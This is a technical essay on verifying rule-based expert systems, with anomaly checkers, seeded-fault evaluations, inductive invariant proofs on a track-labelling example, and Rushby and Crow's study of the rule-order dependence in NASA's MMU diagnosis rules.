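4. Combine each environment for "ship" with each environment for "plane". This gives {slow(t), low(t), transponder(t)} and {slow(t), low(t), high(t)}.
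5. Discard any combination that contains a forbidden one. The second goes, because nothing is both high and low.
6. Report what remains, together with the rules that lead there.

According to the report, a slow, low track with an aircraft transponder gets both labels through T1, T2, T3 and T5. A helicopter hovering over the sea would fit this description. The engineer can add a condition to T1, or declare the combination impossible if no helicopters fly in the area.

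Other tools reach the same result in different ways. EVA, from the aerospace company Lockheed, tries to prove the whole forbidden combination at once, assuming each input the proof needs. KB-Reducer, from AT&T Bell Laboratories, works forwards from the inputs, building a list of the environments that produce each conclusion. Preece and colleagues describe the approach of COVADIS, a French system from 1988, as very similar to KB-Reducer's.

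The amount of computation depends on the number of environments. Each input may be present, negated or irrelevant, so n inputs allow up to 3ⁿ environments, or about 850 billion for 25 inputs. Allen Ginsberg, who developed KB-Reducer, argued that rule bases would rarely reach this maximum, because somebody would have to write rules that distinguish all those cases. His program needed ten hours and 35,000 environments for 570 rules. Boeing later used a version of it on seven of its systems. Preece (1994) reports in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that none of them came near the worst case, although the tool still needed a great deal of computation.

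Gaps are harder to find than contradictions, because a search for gaps has to consider inputs that no rule mentions together. COVER limits the search to combinations of inputs that the existing rules relate to one another, and it tries small combinations first. For one rule base with 49 parameters of three values each, it generated about 11,000 combinations, while a complete table would have had 3⁴⁹ (about 2.4 × 10²³). Starting small also makes the reports shorter. The two gaps in the cytoxan table differ only in whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, so COVER could report them as one. However, COVER may miss a gap that involves two inputs that no rule connects, even if they matter together in practice.

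COVER therefore runs its fastest checks first. These look for gaps, such as a condition that no input or rule can satisfy, and their running time grows in proportion to the number of rules. COVER then compares pairs of rules, and after that it checks the chains. When Preece's group applied the tool to systems from Bell Canada, NASA, 3M and the British health services, the fastest checks found the largest share of the faults.

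### Seventy-seven seeded faults

The best figures on how many faults such tools catch come from Preece, Talbot and Vignollet (1997), in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*. They used GIBUS, a 207-rule system that monitors the batteries of satellites in low orbit for the European Space Agency. Bad battery management can shorten a satellite's life and in extreme cases destroy it. GIBUS had already been validated, so the researchers treated it as correct and had different people independently put a total of 77 plausible faults into three copies.

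They then tried three tools on each copy. SACCO, a consistency checker, looked for malformed, conflicting, circular and redundant rules. A simple completeness checker compared how the rules used each attribute with how they should use it. For example, if a fault deletes the only rule that sets an attribute, the attribute looks like an input. The third tool, SYCOJET, generated and ran test cases, providing a comparison with ordinary testing.

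| Type of fault | Seeded | Found by any tool | SACCO | Completeness checker | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing slip | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong object or class | 13 | 13 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Wrong attribute | 12 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong attribute value | 14 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Faulty condition | 13 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Faulty conclusion | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
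| Deleted rule | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 77 | 55 | 30 | 26 | 25 |

Together the tools found 55 faults, or 71% of the total. Only testing found ten of these, so the two tools that read the rules found the other 45, or 58% of the total. The tools overlapped less than one might expect, with 31 of the 55 faults each found by only one tool. Wrong numbers were very hard to detect from the rules alone. If somebody types 30 instead of 300 as the speed that separates ships from planes, the rules are still consistent and complete, and the mistake shows up only when they are compared with the real world.

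Reading the rules also took less time than testing. For each faulty copy, SACCO took 16 minutes of computer time and two hours of human analysis, and the completeness checker took one second of computer time and four hours of human analysis. Testing took two days of human analysis, plus about two days of computer time to generate the cases. Those cases were meant to exercise at most 46% of the rules, and more cases might have found more faults.

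These figures probably make the tools look better than they are in one respect and worse in another. The researchers dismissed any anomaly that also appeared in the correct version of GIBUS. A developer has no correct version to compare with and must investigate every report, so the study doesn't measure the effort spent on false alarms. The researchers also did not run SACCO's search through chains of rules. That search needs declarations of what is inconsistent, and the experts had trouble remembering the details because they were interviewed long after the system was built. The 58% therefore comes from fairly shallow checks and is little evidence of how well the backward search for forbidden pairs would have done.

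An earlier study at the University of Minnesota concluded the opposite, that manual testing worked very well and a consistency checker poorly. But its system had only 41 rules, few enough to test exhaustively, and its checker compared only pairs of rules. Rushby and Crow also tried a simple checker on the NASA rule base discussed later, where the faults were real.

### Why a clean report is not a proof

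Under the definitions of the four anomalies, a conclusion that follows from some inputs must still follow when more inputs arrive, and nothing ever withdraws it. R1 to R3 do not work this way.

Suppose every track is either slow or fast, and the engineer forbids two combinations, slow with fast and ship with plane. We can ignore the "not" conditions here, since dropping a condition only makes conclusions easier to reach. "Ship" then requires slow(t), "plane" requires fast(t), and no permissible environment contains both, so the checker finds no ambivalence. Track 7 still gets both labels, because the checker examines one set of inputs at a time, while working memory can contain a label from the old reading alongside a label from the new one.

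R3's conditions are exactly the forbidden combination, so the checker reports that R3 can never fire, which counts as a form of redundancy. If an engineer deleted R3 because of this report, the double label would become permanent. The two remaining rules would have none of the four anomalies but would still break the invariant.

One can fix the missed violation by being more cautious about inputs. Let E contain every input that arrives at any time during a run, and let C(E) contain E and everything that the rules could add to it if one ignored all "not" conditions and all retractions. Then

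W ⊆ C(E) at every step.

Every fact in W is also in C(E) at the start. A rule can fire only if its positive conditions are in W, and therefore in C(E), so the facts it adds are in C(E) too. Retraction only makes W smaller. So if C(E) never contains both ship(t) and plane(t), no run ever records both, whatever conflict resolution the engine uses. For a rule base whose inputs are fixed before the run starts, an exhaustive search for ambivalence with these simplifications therefore amounts to a proof.

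For track 7, E contains both slow(7) and fast(7), so C(E) contains both labels and the search correctly raises the alarm. Unfortunately, it also raises the alarm for a sound repair. Replace R2 and R3 with a rule that swaps the labels in a single firing:

fast(t), ship(t) ⇒ retract ship(t), assert plane(t).

Now a track that starts without labels never has two, because this rule removes "ship" as it adds "plane", and R1 does not apply to a track labelled "plane". C(E) still contains both labels, because it does not account for the retraction. A checker of this kind either misses real violations or rejects sound rules, depending on how it treats inputs that change. Distinguishing the swap from R2 requires a proof that accounts for what each firing removes, as in the next section.

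Firing order causes similar trouble. Developers sometimes write a specific rule and a more general one with the same conclusion, and rely on the engine to try the specific one first. The checker reports the specific rule as redundant. Preece and colleagues think it should report the rule even when the design is deliberate, because the rules may later run on an engine with a different order. Circular rules are often harmless too, and in OPS5-like systems refractoriness usually prevents the endless loop. Preece concluded in 1994 that reading such languages as logic was too approximate for anomaly detection to be very effective.

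EVA included a component for proving that a rule base never violates stated invariants. But the component worked on a translation of the rules into logic, and for languages such as CLIPS, the translation kept only the declarative features, so a proof about the translation may not hold for the rules that run.

### After the 1990s

In 1992, few commercial tools for building expert systems had any verification facilities, and most of those that did ran only simple checks like the ones from 1982. By 1994, Lockheed had stopped developing EVA and nobody was using it, partly because its Prolog implementation was hard to move to other machines. KB-Reducer was in use at Boeing but had never gone into operation at AT&T, where it began. The GIBUS study still described none of the tools as widespread, and attributed this partly to the lack of figures showing that they worked.

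The simplest of these checks has lasted best. Drools, an open-source rule engine, has offered a decision-table analysis that reports gaps and overlapping rules, much as the ONCOCIN checker did. It is useful for the same reasons and has the same limit. Finding no gaps or overlaps in a table doesn't establish what working memory may contain after several rules have fired and the inputs have changed.

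## How is an invariant proved for every possible run?

The search for forbidden combinations could not tell R2 from a sound repair, because it ignored what each firing removes. Rushby and Crow give a proof rule that takes removals into account. To prove that a condition I is an invariant, an engineer has to establish two things:

1. I(W₀) is true, where W₀ is the initial working memory.
2. For every rule k, every substitution θ and every working memory W, if I(W) is true and rule k is applicable to W under θ, then I((W − Rₖθ) ∪ Aₖθ) is true.

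A condition that meets both obligations is an inductive invariant.

Although neither obligation is about a whole run, together they cover runs of any length. If some run broke I, there would be a first state in which I was false. That state can't be W₀, because of obligation 1, so the engine must have reached it by firing an applicable rule in a state where I was true. Obligation 2 says that this is impossible. The argument is mathematical induction on the number of steps.

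The engineer reasons about an arbitrary track x, assuming only I and the rule's conditions. The result therefore holds for every track, so the engineer doesn't have to check each one separately, even if there are thousands. A firing on x doesn't change the labels of other tracks, so if those tracks were acceptable before, they are acceptable afterwards.

The first obligation is usually trivial because most systems start with no labels. It matters more for a system that restarts from a saved file, because every file the system may load is a possible W₀. If one of these files contains a track with two labels, the proof does not cover runs that start from that file.

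Rushby and Crow's model has no input, so their obligations mention only rules. The track system also needs an obligation for each way in which the sensor can change working memory. Three kinds of sensor step are enough here:

- speed-up, which replaces slow(t) with fast(t);
- slow-down, which replaces fast(t) with slow(t);
- new track, which adds one speed for a track that working memory does not yet mention.

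If the invariant I is true before such a step, it must be true afterward. The proof then covers any sequence of readings and firings, but only for the inputs on the list. If an operator can also type in labels by hand, that is a fourth kind of step. It can make I false, because the operator could add "ship" to a track that already has "plane".

### Repairing the track rules

Let I be the requirement that no track is labelled both ship and plane. R2 does not meet the second obligation. It can fire when the working memory is {fast(7), ship(7)}, which satisfies I, but the result is {fast(7), ship(7), plane(7)}, which violates it. This same step went wrong in track 7's run, and it can be found by attempting the proof, without running the system.

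R3, the clean-up rule, passes because it applies only when some track has both labels. I(W) is already false in that case, so there is nothing to check. R3 never fires if the other rules preserve I, and if they don't, the invariant has failed before R3 can act. R3 therefore contributes nothing to the proof, and the repair has to go into R2.

The corrected system keeps R1 and replaces R2 and R3 with two rules:

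- R2a: fast(t), ship(t) ⇒ retract ship(t), assert plane(t)
- R2b: fast(t), not ship(t), not plane(t) ⇒ assert plane(t)

The table checks each kind of step for an arbitrary track x.

| Step | What it requires | Labels of x afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | slow(x), neither label | "ship" only |
| R2a | fast(x), ship(x) | "plane" only |
| R2b | fast(x), neither label | "plane" only |
| Speed-up | slow(x) | As before |
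| Slow-down | fast(x) | As before |
| New track | No record of x | None |

No step gives x a second label, so I is an invariant if the system starts without labels. Track 7 now goes directly from {fast(7), ship(7)} to {fast(7), plane(7)}. The proof took seven checks, one for the start and six for the steps, and the same seven would be enough for ten thousand tracks.

R2a also passes if an engineer counts the moment between its two actions as a state. It retracts "ship" before it asserts "plane", so the track has no label at that moment, which invariant I allows.

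### Properties of single steps

A transition property T needs no obligation about the start, since it concerns steps rather than states. Rushby and Crow require that

applicable(k, θ, W) ⇒ T(W, (W − Rₖθ) ∪ Aₖθ)

for every k, θ and W. The ban on turning a track labelled only "plane" into one labelled only "ship" is easy to prove for the corrected rules, because none of them retracts "plane", and neither does the sensor.

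Some transition properties can be proved only with an invariant. Suppose that no step may remove the label "ship" from a slow track. R2a is the only rule that retracts "ship", and it requires the track to be fast. But the formula above covers every conceivable W, including {slow(9), fast(9), ship(9)}, where track 9 is both slow and fast. R2a removes the label there, so it fails the check. The engineer can first prove that no track ever has two speeds. This is an inductive invariant because no rule changes the speeds and each sensor step leaves a track with exactly one. The engineer can then add it to the left-hand side of the formula, and R2a passes.

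Some safety properties consist of one invariant and one transition property. Rushby and Crow cite computer security as proof that at least some important requirements can take this form.

### A true invariant that fails the test

The second obligation is stricter than it needs to be. An invariant only has to be true in every reachable state, but the obligation covers steps from every state that satisfies I, including unreachable ones. A requirement can therefore be true throughout every run and still fail the obligation.

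A small change to the corrected rules is enough to show this. Suppose that a colleague wants working memory to record which tracks are in the air. R2a and R2b now assert air(t) along with plane(t), and R1 tests for "air" where it used to test for "plane":

- R1: slow(t), not air(t), not ship(t) ⇒ assert ship(t)
- R2a: fast(t), ship(t) ⇒ retract ship(t), assert plane(t), assert air(t)
- R2b: fast(t), not ship(t), not plane(t) ⇒ assert plane(t), assert air(t)

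No run of this system gives a track two labels, because every track labelled "plane" also has "air", which stops R1 from applying. But the working memory {slow(7), plane(7)} satisfies I, and R1 is applicable to it because air(7) and ship(7) are both absent. Firing R1 gives {slow(7), plane(7), ship(7)}, so the check fails.

A failed check can mean that the rules are wrong or that the condition is too weak to support its own proof. Here it is the condition, because {slow(7), plane(7)} is unreachable. The engineer has to say why it is unreachable, in a form that the proof can use. The natural choice is

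J: plane(t) ∈ W ⇒ air(t) ∈ W, for every track t.

The pair "I and J" passes every check. Both conditions are true at the start, when there are no labels. R1 requires air(x) to be absent. By J, plane(x) is then absent too, so adding "ship" gives x only one label. R1 does not change "plane" or "air", so J stays true. R2a removes "ship" and adds both "plane" and "air", which satisfies both conditions. R2b adds the same two labels to a track that had no "ship" to remove. The sensor steps change only speeds, which appear in neither condition. So "I and J" is an inductive invariant, and therefore I is true in every reachable state. This technique is called inductive strengthening, because the engineer proves more than the requirement when the requirement alone cannot be proved.

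J came from knowing how the rules work, but an engineer can also reach it by following the failed checks. R1 goes wrong only on a slow track with "plane" and without "air". The narrowest addition that excludes this case is

K: slow(t) ∈ W and plane(t) ∈ W ⇒ air(t) ∈ W.

With K added, R1 passes, but slow-down now fails because it turns {fast(7), plane(7)} into {slow(7), plane(7)}. To exclude that case, the invariant must also require "air" for fast planes. Every track has a speed, so the two additions amount to J, and no further check fails. If the sensor could never report a slow-down, K would have been enough.

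Every true invariant I has a strengthening that is inductive. One is "W is reachable", which is true of W₀, is preserved by every step by definition, and implies I. The difficulty is finding one that somebody can write down and check. The set of reachable states of a large rule base rarely has a short description, so the engineer looks for a simple condition between I and reachability that excludes the states that block the proof. J does not involve speeds or how tracks get their labels, yet it excludes all of those states.

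### Leaving the choice of rule open

The second obligation uses applicable(k, θ, W) instead of select(W), the function that represents conflict resolution, so the proof covers every applicable rule, including those the engine would not have selected. Rushby and Crow call this weak verification, meaning proof of a property that holds whatever conflict resolution the engine uses. It is based on the approximate semantics that Rushby and Whitehurst proposed the year before.

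The proof doesn't require anyone to write down select. It also still holds if the developers switch to another strategy, change the priorities, reorder the rules in the file or install a new release of the engine that breaks ties differently.

The price is that weak verification cannot prove anything that is true only because of the engine's choices. Suppose that a developer keeps the original R1 and R2 but replaces R3 with a rule that acts earlier:

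R3a: fast(t), ship(t) ⇒ retract ship(t), with a higher salience than R1 and R2.

When track 7 speeds up, R3a and R2 are both applicable. An engine that always follows salience fires R3a first, which leaves {fast(7)}, and then R2 adds "plane". Such an engine never gives a track two labels. Weak verification still rejects R2, because R2 is applicable to {fast(7), ship(7)} and would create a double label there.

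This resembles the failure with "air", but strengthening does not help because the state {fast(7), ship(7)} is reachable. From that state, an engine that ignored salience would break the requirement, so the requirement is false under weak verification.

The developer can move the priority into the rules. If R2 also requires "not ship(t)", it can no longer fire too early, and salience no longer matters. Rushby and Crow suggest that such translations may often be possible. In their example, one rule applies when fact C is present, and a higher-priority rule applies when C and E are both present. Adding "not E" to the first rule makes the priority unnecessary.

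Alternatively, the engineer can put just the relevant part of the policy into the proof. For salience, the second obligation gains one more assumption:

I(W), rule k is applicable to W under θ, and no rule of higher salience is applicable to W ⇒ I((W − Rₖθ) ∪ Aₖθ).

R2 now passes. If R2 may fire on x, then x is fast and R3a is not applicable, so x has no label "ship". Recency and the treatment of ties remain unspecified. Sinz (2001) made a similar compromise for the rules in IBM's System Automation software. He looked for loops in which one rule changes a variable and another changes it back. Whether a possible loop occurs may depend on the order in which the software evaluates its variables, so he checked a second condition that took this order into account.

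Weak verification also cannot generally establish which result a program computes, because different choices may lead to different results. It would help to know that the program is confluent, meaning that all choices lead to the same result. The Knuth-Bendix test is a standard test for confluence in systems of rewriting rules. Rushby and Crow found that such tests do not carry over to rule bases, although an earlier SRI report had conjectured that they might. Their counterexample has four rules. The first replaces the fact A with B, the second replaces A with C, the third replaces B with D, and the fourth replaces C with D unless working memory contains E.

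The test checks rules that compete for the same fact. Only the first two rules compete, and since B and C both lead to D, the test finds no problem. But if working memory starts as {A, E}, a run through B ends with {D, E}, while a run through C gets stuck at {C, E}. The negated condition causes this difference, and a priority among the rules can have the same effect.

When proof in advance is not feasible, a program can still check the result of each run. Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues (*Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean*, 2025) used the proof assistant Lean to build a verified checker for the results of engines that run Datalog, a rule language whose basic form only adds facts. The engine itself does not have to be verified, but the check has to be repeated for every result, whereas an invariant is proved only once.

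### The cost of a new rule

A new rule normally needs only one new check, however many rules there are already, because the second obligation applies to each rule separately. This makes preserving an invariant easier than the general problem Parnas complained about, that nobody can predict what a new rule will do to the rest of a rule base. For example, a rule that withdraws the label "ship" from a track the radar has lost cannot create a double label, because it only removes one. A developer who adds this rule does not have to recheck R1, R2a or R2b.

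Deleting a rule needs no check, because it only removes a proof obligation. Adding a condition to a rule needs none either, because the rule then applies in fewer states. Either change could still break a liveness property. Without R1, for instance, slow tracks would never get a label.

A proof that relies on salience is more fragile. R2 passed its check only because R3a had priority over it, so deleting R3a or lowering its salience breaks the proof for R2, even if R2 itself hasn't changed.

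Supporting conditions such as J are easier to overlook. In the version with "air", suppose that somebody adds a rule for aircraft that have landed:

landed(t), air(t) ⇒ retract air(t).

The rule seems reasonable, and it preserves I because it changes neither label. But it breaks J, because it leaves tracks that have "plane" but not "air". Once track 7 has landed and slowed down, R1 adds "ship" to it, so the track has both labels even though R1 has not changed since the original proof.

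The one check for a new rule must therefore cover the whole strengthened condition. If the rule fails only on the supporting part, the developers can either change the rule, here by making it retract "plane" as well, or look for a different supporting condition and check every existing rule against it. They also have to check all the rules again when the requirement grows. For example, if they add a third label, "helicopter", and want at most one label per track, a rule that excludes "plane" may not exclude "helicopter".

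A new rule may also depend on a new kind of input. The landing rule needs someone or something to supply landed(t), and supplying it is another kind of step the proof must check.

### Three early methods

Around 1990, three groups in the United States adapted existing proof methods to rule bases. Each group's method has a different way to state the obligation that R2b preserves I.

Richard Waldinger and Mark Stickel used general theorem proving. In *Proving properties of rule-based systems* (1991), they translate each validation task into a conjecture and try to prove it with SNARK, a theorem prover that can reason by mathematical induction. The proofs use a "system theory", a set of axioms that describe the rules, how the rule language works and the subject domain. There, R2b might become the axiom that if a state contains fast(t) and neither label, firing R2b leads to a state with the same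 facts plus plane(t). The obligation is then a conjecture about any two states that this axiom connects.

Besides invariants, the method covers termination, the detection of anomalies and the generation of test cases, and it handles rules that delete facts. In their 1992 article of the same title, Waldinger and Stickel recommend writing the specification gradually, by trying to prove a series of conjectures. J was found in this way, when the failed proof of I showed what else had to be true. Waldinger and Stickel had applied SNARK to "a number of simple rule-based systems".

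According to Preece, Honeywell adapted the program verification techniques of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. These suit rule bases because Dijkstra's guarded loop closely resembles the recognise-act cycle. The loop consists of commands, each with a condition called a guard. It repeatedly picks any command whose guard is true and carries it out, until no guard is true. Dijkstra did not specify which command to pick when several guards are true, so a proof about the loop is already a weak verification.

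His central tool is the weakest precondition. For a command c and a condition I, wp(c, I) is true in exactly those states from which c is certain to finish in a state that satisfies I. The obligation for a rule becomes

I and the rule's conditions ⇒ wp(the rule's actions, I).

One calculates the weakest precondition by working backwards through the actions. For the original R2 on track x, the only action is to assert plane(x), so the weakest precondition is that x has no label "ship" and no other track has both labels. R2's conditions, fast(x) and not plane(x), do not guarantee that x has no label "ship". Adding this missing condition to R2 produces R2b. Fast tracks already labelled "ship" then need their own rule, R2a. The same calculation for R1 in the version with "air" leads to K.

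When a guarded loop stops, the invariant is true and every guard is false, so we can also draw conclusions about the end of a run. For the corrected track rules without "air", no slow track can then be unlabelled, because R1 would apply to it. No fast track can be unlabelled or labelled "ship", because R2b or R2a would apply. Together with the invariant I, this means each track has exactly one label and every fast track is labelled "plane".

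The engineer still has to show that the loop stops, usually by finding a quantity that every firing reduces and that cannot fall forever. Rushby and Crow state a similar termination condition for CLIPS-like programs. For the track rules, the quantity can be the number of tracks to which some rule applies. Each firing settles one track, so if no new reading arrives, ten tracks need at most ten firings. In this small system, weak verification establishes most of the output.

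The third method comes from Washington University in St. Louis. Gamble and colleagues represent a rule base in Swarm, a language for concurrent programs, and use the proof logic that already existed for it. They describe Swarm as the first model with rule-based notation to have such a logic. Cunningham and Roman (2003), in *A UNITY-style Programming Logic for Shared Dataspace Programs*, set out the logic in detail, though it was in use by 1991. A Swarm program works on a collection of facts through "transactions", which are similar to rules. When a transaction runs, Swarm evaluates its conditions, then deletes facts, then inserts new ones, in the same order as the formula for firing a rule. The obligation for R2b reads

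{I} R2b {I},

meaning that if I is true before R2b runs, it is true afterwards. A condition is an invariant if it is true at the start and every possible transaction preserves it, which is Rushby and Crow's proof rule in another notation.

Cunningham and Roman's small example is a buffer through which a producer passes numbers to a consumer. The invariant is that the buffer never holds more than one value. The proof takes a few lines because the buffer starts empty, the consumer only removes values, and the producer inserts a single value only when the buffer is empty.

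Their larger example labels the regions of a digital image, which are connected sets of pixels of equal brightness. Each pixel starts with its own coordinates as its label, and smaller labels spread from neighbour to neighbour until the whole region has the smallest one. The main invariant states, among other things, that every pixel has exactly one label and that the label belongs to the pixel's own region. The labels alone are not enough to prove this, because a transaction carries a label to the next pixel and might bring one from another region. Cunningham and Roman therefore first prove that every label in transit belongs to the region of the pixel it is going to, a supporting invariant that plays the same role as J.

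Swarm transactions can create new transactions while the program runs, whereas Rushby and Crow's model does not let rules create new rules. Proofs about Swarm programs account for this by covering every transaction that the program's declared types permit, whether or not it exists yet.

Swarm also supports proofs of liveness properties, such as that an empty buffer will eventually receive a value. These proofs assume that every waiting transaction eventually runs. Rule engines don't guarantee this, so the proofs may not carry over to one. Invariant proofs don't need the assumption and carry over whatever conflict resolution the engine uses. However, *Formal Verification of Pure Production Systems Programs* (Roman, Gamble and Ball, 1991) restricts the method to programs without conflict resolution and illustrates it on one simple program.

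Preece's 1994 survey listed these three methods and a fourth, IBM's adaptation of its "Cleanroom" development method. He wrote that only the IBM work had succeeded on an industrial scale and that the others had been applied "only to small 'toy' systems". The number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of rules, so it was probably not the obstacle. The track rules needed one supporting condition and the image program needed several, but such small examples give little idea of how many a rule base with hundreds of rules would need, or whether its developers could find them.

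## What happened when a NASA fault-diagnosis rule base was examined?

Rushby and Crow tried their proof rule on a program written by others, a prototype of 104 CLIPS rules that looked for faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit (MMU), mainly in its control electronics. The MMU was a backpack with nitrogen thrusters that let an astronaut fly around outside a spacecraft. The proof failed because the program worked only if the engine chose rules in an order that CLIPS did not guarantee.

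### The backpack and its rules

The MMU had two sets of control electronics, side A and side B, with twelve thrusters each. They turned the astronaut's commands into signals that opened thruster valves. In primary mode the two sides shared the work, and in backup mode one side controlled the unit alone. After a failure in primary mode, the astronaut had to shut off a side at random and work out from there which one was faulty. Engineers at McDonnell Douglas wrote the prototype in the late 1980s to see whether AI technology could take over this job. Its 104 rules fall into four groups:

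- 73 rules for the correct thruster combinations;
- 14 rules for recovery after one side fails;
- 7 rules for testing the tanks and thrusters;
- 10 rules for printing messages and running the demonstration.

The first group of rules is effectively a table. The astronaut can command movement in either direction along three axes or rotation in either direction about them, which makes twelve commands. The automatic attitude control can command only the six rotations. With a rule for each of these 18 cases on each of two sides and in each of two modes, the group has 72 nearly identical rules. For example, when the astronaut commands a positive pitch in primary mode, side A should turn on thrusters B1 and F3. If either is off, or any other thruster on side A is on, one rule asserts that there is a failure and that side A is suspect.

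Rushby and Crow drew the whole diagnostic procedure as a state diagram. Each state is a test or a final decision, and each test has one arrow for "good" and one for "bad". In words, the diagram says:

1. Test side A in primary mode and, if it passes, side B. If both pass, there is nothing to do.
2. If a side fails, test that side in backup mode.
3. Whatever the result, test the other side in backup mode too.
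4. If both sides pass in backup mode, use the one that did not fail in primary mode. If only one passes, use that one. If neither passes, call for help.

### Four minimum requirements

Before turning to the code, Rushby and Crow wrote down what any system for detecting, isolating and recovering from faults should achieve at a minimum:

1. Faults in a certain class do not go undetected (liveness).
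2. The system does not detect spurious faults (safety).
3. Recovery leaves the equipment in an operational, or at least safe, configuration (liveness).
4. The process of diagnosis and recovery never itself puts the equipment into an unsafe state (safety).

The fourth, like the ban on double labels, applies at every step, and the prototype's procedure probably violates it. NASA's documentation promised that the MMU would keep working after one failure, not two. Rushby and Crow inferred that a side that had failed in primary mode would almost certainly fail in backup mode too. Yet the procedure gives the suspect side sole control for its backup test, when that side could turn on the wrong thrusters with an astronaut attached. Rushby and Crow suggested switching to the other side first and trying the suspect side only if the other side also failed.

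They couldn't take this further because the prototype's model of the MMU differed too much from the real one. The proof needed something more specific, so they used the procedure implemented in the code as the specification. They then had to prove only a transition property, namely that the program carries out the procedure's steps in the right order.

### A test that leaves no record

The proof would be fairly easy if working memory held a fact such as "state 3" and each rule replaced one state with the next. The prototype instead spreads its state over about ten kinds of fact, and every diagnostic rule tests at least two of them. In simplified form, the rules for a suspect side A are as follows:

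- Suspect: failure, suspect(A), on(A), on(B) ⇒ retract failure, retract on(B), assert off(B)
- Test: on(A), off(B), side A's thrusters do not match the command ⇒ assert failure, assert suspect(A)
- Good: suspect(A), on(A), off(B), not failure ⇒ treat side A as sound
- Bad: failure, suspect(A), on(A), off(B) ⇒ record that side A has failed

"Test" stands for a dozen rules, one for each of the astronaut's commands. None of them fires if side A is sound, so the program has no record of a successful test. It treats side A as sound when no test rule has fired.

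After the Suspect rule fires, working memory contains suspect(A), on(A) and off(B), but no longer contains "failure". In the state diagram, this combination means side A has passed its backup test, but the test hasn't happened yet. If side A is faulty, both Good and one of the Test rules now apply. They have the same salience, so the diagnosis depends on which one the engine picks.

Weak verification can't establish the required sequence, because it has to allow for an engine that picks Good. A supporting invariant could not rule out this state, because the program reaches it whenever side A is faulty in both modes.

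Even when the engine picks the Test rule, working memory has been wrong for one step. The Suspect rule moves the program from "side A needs a backup test" to "side A has passed" without checking the thrusters, and the Test rule then reverses this. As with R3 and track 7's second label, the error is corrected only after it occurs. A favourable order only ensures that the correction comes before any other rule acts on the false record.

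### Two orders, two diagnoses

After an exhaustive study of the code, Rushby and Crow still could not see how the program detected a fault in the side it suspected first, so they began to experiment with the CLIPS engine. In one experiment, they kept the command at negative pitch and side A faulty in both modes, and changed only the position of the rules in the file.

| Firing | Test rules come first in the file | Recovery rules come first in the file |
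|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primary test finds a fault in side A | Primary test finds a fault in side A |
| 2 | Side A becomes suspect | Side A becomes suspect |
| 3 | Backup test finds a fault in side A | Side A counts as good |
| 4 | Side A counts as bad | Side B counts as good |
| 5 | The system reports that side A has failed | |

With the recovery rules first, the program suspects side A, never tests it in backup mode and declares it good.

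The final choice of side may still be correct. If both sides seem good, the procedure uses the one that did not fail at first, here side B, which it would also have chosen after a correct diagnosis, so the final choice alone does not reveal the error. The error matters if side B is faulty too. The same order would presumably let side B through untested, and the system would then give control to a faulty side instead of calling for help.

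CLIPS does not specify which of two rules with equal salience fires first, but the version Rushby and Crow used preferred the rule that came earlier in the file, other things being equal. The prototype's developers had apparently come to rely on this. Their mistake was understandable, because nothing they saw when running the program contradicted it. The program already had eight levels of salience, and controlling the order properly would have required more levels.

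Explicit states would make the order irrelevant. Suppose that the Suspect rule asserted awaiting(A), and that these two rules replaced Test, Good and Bad:

- awaiting(A), side A's thrusters match the command ⇒ retract awaiting(A), assert passed(A)
- awaiting(A), side A's thrusters do not match the command ⇒ retract awaiting(A), assert failed(A)

Only one of these rules can apply to a given set of readings. The fact passed(A) can appear only in a step that starts from matching thrusters, so the transition property holds under any conflict resolution strategy. This requires more code, because the rules must now recognise a match as well as a mismatch. Working memory lists every thruster as on or off, so a rule for one command could recognise a match by listing the twelve correct values.

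This repair follows Rushby and Crow's example of how a rule with explicit states might look, but they did not rewrite the prototype that way. They also doubted that passing once is enough to trust a side, and the proof would not settle that question.

### The remaining faults

The study lists eleven problems, some of them only matters of style. Several are slips that a reader can find without running the program:

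- One rule asserts "checking thruster" where the others use "checking thrusters", and it misspells another fact as well.
- Two rules have the same name.
- Four of the 24 rules for the automatic attitude control require automatic attitude hold to be off, although they should require it to be on.
- One fuel rule omits the check that no other failure is present.
- The rules assert four facts that no rule ever uses.

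CLIPS let a program assert any fact, so a misspelling created a new fact that no other rule matched. A separate checking utility that came with CLIPS helped find the misspellings and the duplicate name.

Christopher Landauer found three of these slips in the same rule base mostly by counting, as he describes in NASA's *First CLIPS Conference Proceedings* (1990). The word "thruster" occurred once and "thrusters" 40 times. One rule name occurred twice for side B but only once for side A, although the two sides should mirror each other. Two combinations of the conditions for attitude hold and the gyro occurred 53 and 20 times, but the symmetry of the commands implied 49 and 24. The four faulty attitude rules caused the difference.

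Landauer did not trace how the rules enable one another, because the computation was too large. He also does not report the dependence on rule order, which counting could not have revealed because the counts are the same in any order. *Testing validation tools on CLIPS-based expert systems* reports that Lockheed's developers also tried EVA on this rule base.

Rushby and Crow then ran the program on test cases from eleven classes of input, chosen so that the program should handle all inputs in a class alike. A generator produced thousands of cases, which covered seven of the classes exhaustively. The other four classes, which mostly mirrored these for the opposite side, got two to five cases each. The program failed in four of the eleven classes.

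In one of these, there is no command. Any thruster that is on must then be faulty, but the program goes into an infinite loop and never reports the fault. This is a liveness failure. Each state in the loop might satisfy every invariant, so finding the failure by proof would require a termination argument.

In another case, there is more than one command. No test rule applies, so the program reports that both sides are working. In the logged example, the astronaut's controls command a rotation and a movement at once, but on side A only one of the two thrusters needed for the movement is on. The program fires five rules, reports both sides as on and stops.

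The program was right to do this according to the specification they had taken from its code, which said to accept a side without checking it when there were several commands. They still eventually counted it as an error, having noticed the problem while writing their own version of the program in BASIC, a simple conventional language. The specification couldn't have exposed the error, because a specification copied from a program leaves out whatever the program's developers forgot.

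The last two failures occur when the suspect side passes its backup test and the other side does not. Before it has tested the second side, the program announces a "coupled" failure, which would mean that each side works alone. It then tests that side, finds the fault and reaches the correct final configuration, but the astronaut has already received a false message. A requirement on the final result alone would miss this transient violation.

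All of these tests used the original file, whose rule order happened to work, so they could not reveal that another order would break the program. Rushby and Crow recommended a testing mode for CLIPS that would shuffle rules of equal salience whenever the same pattern activated them. The random strategy in later versions of CLIPS allows much the same test.

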